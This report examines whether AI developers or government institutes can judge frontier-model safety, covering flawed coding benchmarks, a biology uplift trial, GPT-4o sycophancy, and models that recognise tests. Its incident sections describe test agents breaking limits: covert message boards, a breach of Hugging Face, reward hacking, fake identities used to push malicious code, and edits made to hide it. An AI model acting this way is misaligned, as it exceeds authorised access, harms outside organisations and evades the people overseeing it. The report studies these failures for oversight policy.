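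OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One problem required a new function with a particular name, which the model could only have guessed.

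The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed even after three engineers had reviewed each one.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. SWE-bench problems come from public code, which developers use as training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its chain of thought included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it publishes its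 own results.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro from the data company Scale AI, after checking it for contamination and finding less. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with help from Claude. The audit found many checks that barely tested the feature in question. One problem would have rejected a correct solution because the benchmark's makers had copied a set of checks containing a mistake that the software's programmers later corrected.

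In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of the benchmark on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

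By then OpenAI had audited the problems, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 flawed problems out of 731, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 problems are flawed, the sound ones could contribute at most 72.6 percentage points to that score, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones.

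Developers deserve credit for finding many of these faults. Few outsiders could have paid for so many test runs and two rounds of expert review, and OpenAI published results that embarrassed it. But it recommended both benchmarks before it discovered how badly they were flawed, and the second time an outsider found serious problems within a day. OpenAI was good at investigating a test it already suspected, but that doesn't mean it knew in advance which tests were sound. A regulator that had written SWE-bench Pro into a rule on OpenAI's advice would have had to remove it within five months. That supports the developers' argument against putting particular tests in law, but not their claim to know which tests to trust.

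### A biology test in a real laboratory

Coding scores affect safety decisions only indirectly. A more direct question is whether a model can help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't show how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over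 eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks, with non-pathogenic materials, that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but that could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

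The people who planned the trial had assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 27% and 12%. Both forecasts were far too high, and the AI group did not show the expected advantage.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A more skilled person with a 2026 model might gain much more, so the result does not show that safeguards against biological misuse are unnecessary. It does show that high scores on written tests were a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory at the time, and that specialists did not foresee this.

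Developers helped produce that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with its design and operations. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but gave them no authority over it. The companies behind the Forum benefit from a finding that AI helps novices little, but the team registered its main measure of success before the work began, which left less room to adjust the result. The companies deserve credit for helping to pay for the trial, but they probably would not have needed it if their own tests had already answered the question.

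### An update that passed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. Before a release, the company runs automatic tests and safety tests, tries the model on a small number of users, and has experienced staff talk to it. This time the automatic tests generally looked good and the users liked the new model, but some of the expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of being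 honest with them, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Management trusted the scores over the testers' unease and released the model. Within two days of ordinary use, it was clear that the testers had noticed a real problem.

The problem came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that together these changes had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

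In this case, the tacit knowledge that developers claim to have was real and correct. Testers who had spent a long time with the models could tell that something was wrong, although they could not quantify it. OpenAI ignored them in favour of figures that mainly measured whether people liked the product, which is also what a company selling it most wants to know. An outside reviewer with no launch to protect might have taken the testers more seriously, but might equally have looked at the good scores and approved the release.

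### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from both companies except o3. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

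The last result can't be interpreted on technical grounds alone, because whether it is safer to refuse too often or to answer wrongly depends on the use. A medical patient might want something different from a student. The two companies had comparable expertise, but each had built different tests and could learn about its own models from the other's. OpenAI cautioned that an exact comparison would be unfair because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. That difference in familiarity is a reason for developers to help outsiders with elicitation, but it doesn't justify relying on one developer's set of tests.

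### Models that recognise a test

A test result is harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognize tests more often. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and people scored 0.92.

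A model that has learned to behave well in tests could behave differently elsewhere. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, and the model's misbehaviour increased in some cases. That experiment requires access to the model's internals, so developers have an advantage here. But it cannot establish how the model would behave in ordinary use, because suppressing those patterns may leave some recognition intact or change something else.

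### How OpenAI lost track of its own agents

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face raises a more basic doubt, because OpenAI did not know what its models were doing while it tested them. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

When a model needs to run programs during training or testing, OpenAI puts it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some sandboxes had no internet access but let the model install software from Artifactory, a package service hosted inside the company. OpenAI intended most of its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) to work separately from one another.

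In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. On May 12, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents later found such notes and added to them, turning the service into a message board. On May 26, an agent reached the internet by getting Artifactory to send a request on its behalf. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

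By July 4 the agents had overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The people leading the response did not know the board existed, and nobody yet understood what it implied about the agents. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had found a way to build another board.

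The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and those agents rarely gave up. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials publicly exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next few days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

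Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected and removed an intruder that appeared to be a system of autonomous AI agents, but did not know which model the agents used. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and used it to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face had thus independently worked out most of what the agents did, without access to OpenAI's systems.

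On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's agents were still active and had turned to the company's internal network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and staff began investigating after an alert about unusual use of credentials. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, a week after the main breach. The same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack to anyone. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

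OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. By late August, it had established that most of the agents already had the answers. They had read online that ExploitGym's scoring program also checked how a model had obtained its answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of passing that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the continued attacks could not have improved their scores.

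OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents. It used automatic monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company is assessing itself, and it made the estimate after using lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

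One team at OpenAI had seen the messages in May, and the on-call staff knew about the board in June, but the people who rebuilt Artifactory in July lacked the information that would have alarmed them. The claim that developers know their models best assumes that everyone in a large company shares what they know. An outside supervisor would probably have missed the first note too. But if OpenAI had been required to report every sandbox escape, someone there would have had to collect these observations and explain them.

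### Other tests that reached real systems

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed to contain their tests. Axios noted that both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

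Google also had trouble with misconfigured tests, and Irregular, an outside security contractor, was involved in some of the tests that went wrong. A contractor can bring skills that a developer lacks, but the developer may then know less about how the test works.

Faulty training tasks are a related problem. A training environment combines a practice task with a program that scores the model's attempts, and flaws in the scoring can lead to reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's environments, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software exploited a security flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI staff reviewed the records after the Hugging Face attack, they found that such attempts had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

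Anthropic checks its training environments for flaws, but has admitted that it had not measured how well the checks work. Catching 95% of faulty environments would justify much more trust in the resulting model than catching 50%, and without a measurement even Anthropic cannot say which figure is closer to its own rate.

### What developers know better, and what nobody knows

Developers' clearest advantage is in elicitation. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness, the attack rate could fall more than 100-fold. Few outsiders could have made that comparison, because it requires an unreleased model, the company's production software and a lot of computing power.

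They also know the training history. OpenAI searched its records for the origin of the unauthorised messages and now believes the behaviour spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to work together. Without such records, an outsider can establish that a finished model does something odd, but usually not why.

Neither advantage shows how well tests predict what a model will do in use. To find out, someone would have to write down predictions before release and compare them with what happened afterwards, for many models and kinds of behaviour. Developers are best placed to do this because they hold the usage data. They can learn quickly about common faults such as sycophancy, but for rare and severe harms they have almost nothing to compare with their predictions.

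Testing more would help only up to a point. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 1,000. That would still allow up to 3,000 incidents over a million uses. Even this limit holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use. They are not if the model detects that it is being tested, or if it runs with different instructions and tools in real use. The tester then cannot calculate a limit, even if the tester developed the model.

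## Have government institutes built expertise of their own?

Developers' mistakes with benchmarks and runaway agents do not prove that a government would do better. The British and American governments founded their testing institutes in 2023, after Eric Schmidt said that nobody in government could get AI safety right. The institutes' record is the best evidence on whether that is still true.

An institute has expertise of its own if its staff can design a demanding test and notice when a result is wrong. It also needs tests that the developers did not write, and enough computing power to run them properly. The most convincing sign of expertise is finding something the developer missed. But even a skilled institute can judge only the models it can access, so its independence also depends on whether developers can refuse access.

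### UK AISI's money and people

UK AISI, a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers, according to a progress report listed on its *Blog*, so its technical team has roughly tripled since then.

Some of UK AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such hires bring tacit knowledge, but someone who left a company in 2023 has never trained one of the agents the institute now tests. UK AISI therefore has to keep hiring or work closely with the companies. It does both,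 and says its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches".

UK AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. In a policy paper, the UK government committed to guaranteeing the institute dedicated computing. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government will invest another £120 million in UK AISI, nearly two years' worth of its current funding. The same budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

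By the standards of government testing this is generous, but £66 million would not pay for one training run of a leading model.

### The tests UK AISI built

UK AISI's best-documented tests concern cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels, covering skills such as breaking into websites, cryptography and finding flaws in software. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in the suite's advanced part, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

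Real attackers have to chain many such steps together, so UK AISI also uses "cyber ranges". It describes these as simulated networks that experts built, with machines, services and weaknesses arranged so that each successful step opens the way to the next. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

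Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the institute's April post, says that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the institute could not tell which of the two models was the better attacker. The test ranges also lack security features that real networks often have, which makes them easier to attack. Still, the test shows that a publicly funded team can build a long, realistic task, run a company's unreleased model through it, and measure how far the model gets.

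Because UK AISI built its own range, developers also cannot easily train on the network the way they trained on SWE-bench's public code, as long as the institute keeps the solution private.

UK AISI has published much of the software it uses. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations and scoring the results, and it has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for running agents inside sandboxes. In 2026 it released Transect, which helps a tester follow what an agent did over a long run, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. Optstop matters because thorough tests are expensive, and the institute has warned that low-budget ones can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). University researchers and smaller institutes can use these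 tools without asking a developer for anything.

### What its testers have found

The companies themselves credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding classifier bypasses that the companies had missed. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer can block a single jailbreak once it learns of it, but a method for producing them is harder to defend against. Developing such a method also takes real skill, because it has to beat filters designed by well-paid specialists.

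UK AISI has also checked its own tests for cheating, and in July 2026 it reported finding some in every one of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. This suggests that its staff read what the models did instead of just collecting scores. That answers, at least for this institute, the worry that a regulator would accept a score without noticing that the model had exploited a loophole.

UK AISI can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A government would want to know this gap when estimating how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, and no single developer has much reason to measure it impartially.

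Nearly all of this evidence comes from UK AISI's own publications, and the institute chooses what to announce. The strongest results are those that led a company to change something, as the classifier findings did. The public record is richest in cybersecurity, where Britain already had skilled people at GCHQ, the intelligence agency where the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer. In biology, UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard but may not survive further training. That finding is useful, but it is different from measuring whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

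### Test runs that reached real people

UK AISI, like the companies, has lost control of a test. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it tested the models with their developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure their full ability. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

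In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

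The agents' activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI did better than OpenAI, which took ten days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but UK AISI had only 122 runs to search and OpenAI's operation was far larger.

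The causes were also familiar. UK AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and the alert came from general security checks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that decision soon enough.

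UK AISI correctly pointed out that its set-up was common practice in frontier evaluations. This is a reason for concern, because an institute that recruits from developers and tests alongside them may pick up their bad habits along with their skills. A fully independent body might have questioned open internet access sooner, but it might equally have been too inexperienced to run the test.

The institute's response to the incident supports its claim to expertise. It published the incident, told GitHub, where the agents had been active, said it would work with METR on an independent review, and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also tested for the behaviour deliberately, this time in simulation, and reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that the target relies on, more often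 than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate measured under those conditions is weak evidence about the product that customers use, but it is a warning for anyone who runs such a model without its filters, as developers and evaluators both do.

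### CAISI has access but little money

The American institute, CAISI, has access to models from as many companies as the British one, with far less money. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified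 settings.

CAISI can also call on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes. They may take part in evaluations and give regular feedback. The state already had weapons specialists in other departments who can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, and no company can claim to know more about this than they do. Few AI developers could make that judgment without hiring someone similar.

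In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, and found two security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then fixed. It has also published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises that work for helping businesses avoid unsafe products. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, CAISI could test them without an agreement with the company.

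CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If an evaluator cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested bringing talented people in for "tours of duty". Such short postings would keep the staff's knowledge current, but many evaluators would expect to work next for the companies they were evaluating.

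A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

### The order to stop publishing

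In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The officials were worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

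The executive order, signed on June 2, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's work. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on June 26 to ask that CAISI be able to continue its mission and publish where possible. He supported the NSA's involvement and called its cybersecurity expertise world-class.

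Budd's letter points to a real ambiguity. The federal government may have gained capacity overall, since the NSA has more hackers than CAISI could hire. But people outside government can't check the quality of a classified test, and university researchers can't learn from it. CAISI's earlier reports let critics judge whether its methods were sound. Results that stay inside government may still be right, but the public has to trust officials, as it previously had to trust the companies.

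By November the situation had worsened. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the institute, now called CAISSI and with "Super Intelligence" in its name, still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that a White House office had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the institute more influence and money, though AP found no sign of the money yet.

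The leadership troubles began in April, when the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. An institute that depends on a few dozen specialists can lose much of its skill in a year like this, because they can leave for better-paid jobs.

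Britain has redirected its institute too, though more gently. In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards security. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a new team on criminal misuse and partnerships with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory. The staff and the testing continued, and UK AISI still publishes research on whether models behave as intended. The American case is more worrying because the government interfered with what the institute could report, as well as with its priorities.

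One CAISI result still reached the public after the June instruction, because UK AISI published a joint assessment in July. The assessment found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Cooperation between institutes thus gives each some protection against its own government, if its partner is free to publish.

### The EU AI Office and the smaller institutes

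The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, has a legal power to demand information about general-purpose models, which UK AISI and CAISI lack. Its technical capacity is less impressive. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technologists. In 2025 the office invited bids for roughly €9 million of outside technical work on AI safety, including help evaluating models for dangerous abilities.

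Buying tests is a sensible way for a new office to start. But as with licensed private overseers, its own staff must be able to tell good contractors' work from bad. A few very good technical staff could be enough for this, so the number of specialists matters more than total headcount.

Smaller institutes have mostly chosen to pool their work. Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to cooperate with UK AISI on evaluation methods and share research findings. Singapore's institute has experimented with double-blind testing. All three institutes belong to an international network on measuring advanced AI. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network met again in Seoul a year later to work on common evaluation practices.

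Pooling makes sense because designing a good test takes much more expertise than running it. An institute with ten staff can run Inspect and concentrate on something the larger institutes do badly, such as testing how models behave in its country's languages. But a mistake in a shared method affects every institute that uses it. If all of them had copied UK AISI's practice of allowing open internet access, its July incident could have happened in several countries at once.

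### Access by permission

UK AISI and CAISI test closed models only because developers let them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving UK AISI access. That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges and criticised the lack of detail about testing at the time of release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research. Google then confirmed that UK AISI had received it only after the release.

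The company accurately said that a government institute had tested its model, but the test came too late to influence the release. UK AISI had no power to object. The year before, it and its American counterpart had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, so what it could learn about a new model depended on which company had made it.

Relations with Google have since improved. In December 2025 UK AISI announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind, which includes joint publications and what UK AISI described in its review of the year as "shared data access". But this too is an agreement that the company can decline to renew. An institute that relies on such agreements has some reason to be tactful in public about a developer whose next model it hopes to see, though nobody has shown that UK AISI or CAISI has softened a finding for this reason, and UK AISI's report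 on Astra was not flattering to OpenAI.

The American executive order lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners; an earlier draft reportedly proposed 90. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and describes a bill from November 2026 that would make NSA reviews compulsory. Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline, so the power to review models would be of little use without enough staff to finish on time.

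### What the institutes still borrow

The institutes depend on developers for more than permission to test. A closed model usually runs on the developer's machines or those of its cloud provider, because the developer keeps control of the weights. UK AISI's priority access to national supercomputers helps it study open-weight models and run its own experiments, but it can't run Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra without their developers' cooperation. The developer also has to supply the version without safeguards and turn off its classifiers, and the institute has to trust that the model it receives is the one the developer says it is.

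Some of the money also comes from AI developers. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million available through UK AISI's Alignment Project, and that Microsoft also contributed. The project pays outside researchers, not the institute's own testers, to work on making AI systems behave as intended. Britain's new biosecurity initiative, which is separate from UK AISI, will rely on industry more directly. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, more than the government's £165 million. A company that pays in credits can offer a great deal at little cost to itself, and a laboratory that has built its work around those credits would find it hard to do without them.

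The institutes are least independent when they try to explain a model's behaviour. UK AISI could read every step its agents took in July and establish exactly what they had done. In October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, and it had already said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate further. If the cause lay in how Anthropic had trained the model, Anthropic held the records that would confirm it.

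## What outside evaluators can learn with the access they are given

A government institute can offer a developer something in return for access, such as classified expertise. Nonprofits like METR, specialist organisations like Apollo Research, and university researchers have less to bargain with, so they mostly see what a company agrees to show them. What they can conclude depends on how deeply they can examine the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, which Charnock and colleagues treat as separate dimensions of access. A tester with three days to inspect a model's internals may learn less than one with a month who can only query it.

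### What each kind of access can establish

A tester who can only query a model can more easily show that it is dangerous than that it is safe. If the model writes working malware, the tester knows it can, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, is refusing, or was asked badly. Reading the model's chain of thought helps distinguish refusal from inability. But nobody can try every possible input, and querying has been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Stephen Casper of MIT, one of Charnock's co-authors, had already argued with other colleagues in 2024 that query-only, or black-box, access was not enough for a rigorous audit.

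Grey-box access gives better estimates of rare behaviour. Suppose a model would answer a certain request with a particular set of dangerous instructions once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing them, but users who sent the same request ten million times would see them about 100 times. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability the model gives to each word of the instructions and multiply these together to get the 1-in-100,000 figure. This works only for wording the tester thought to check. Grey-box access can also let testers retrain the model on their own data, which may bring out abilities that refusal training had hidden.

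Testers with white-box access can look for patterns inside a model, such as those associated with lying, or alter them and see what changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access produces the most accurate assessments, because some attacks on a model's internals reveal abilities that querying misses.

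Evaluators do not learn how a company tested its model just by having access to it. A company might report that its model did badly on a biology test without mentioning that it ran the test with the safeguards on. Evaluators could see this in the full test report, but companies often give them much less. In one case, OpenAI gave METR an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. METR could not check the statement. Still, a company takes more risk by signing a specific false statement than by staying silent.

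The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most five. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. But if access lasts longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up testing a version that is never released.

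Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to the Code's undefined requirement of "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | The model has certain abilities or weaknesses, but others may remain hidden |
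| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A closer estimate of the most the model can do and where its safeguards are weak |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and data-filtering records | The most reliable judgement available about hidden abilities and behaviour |

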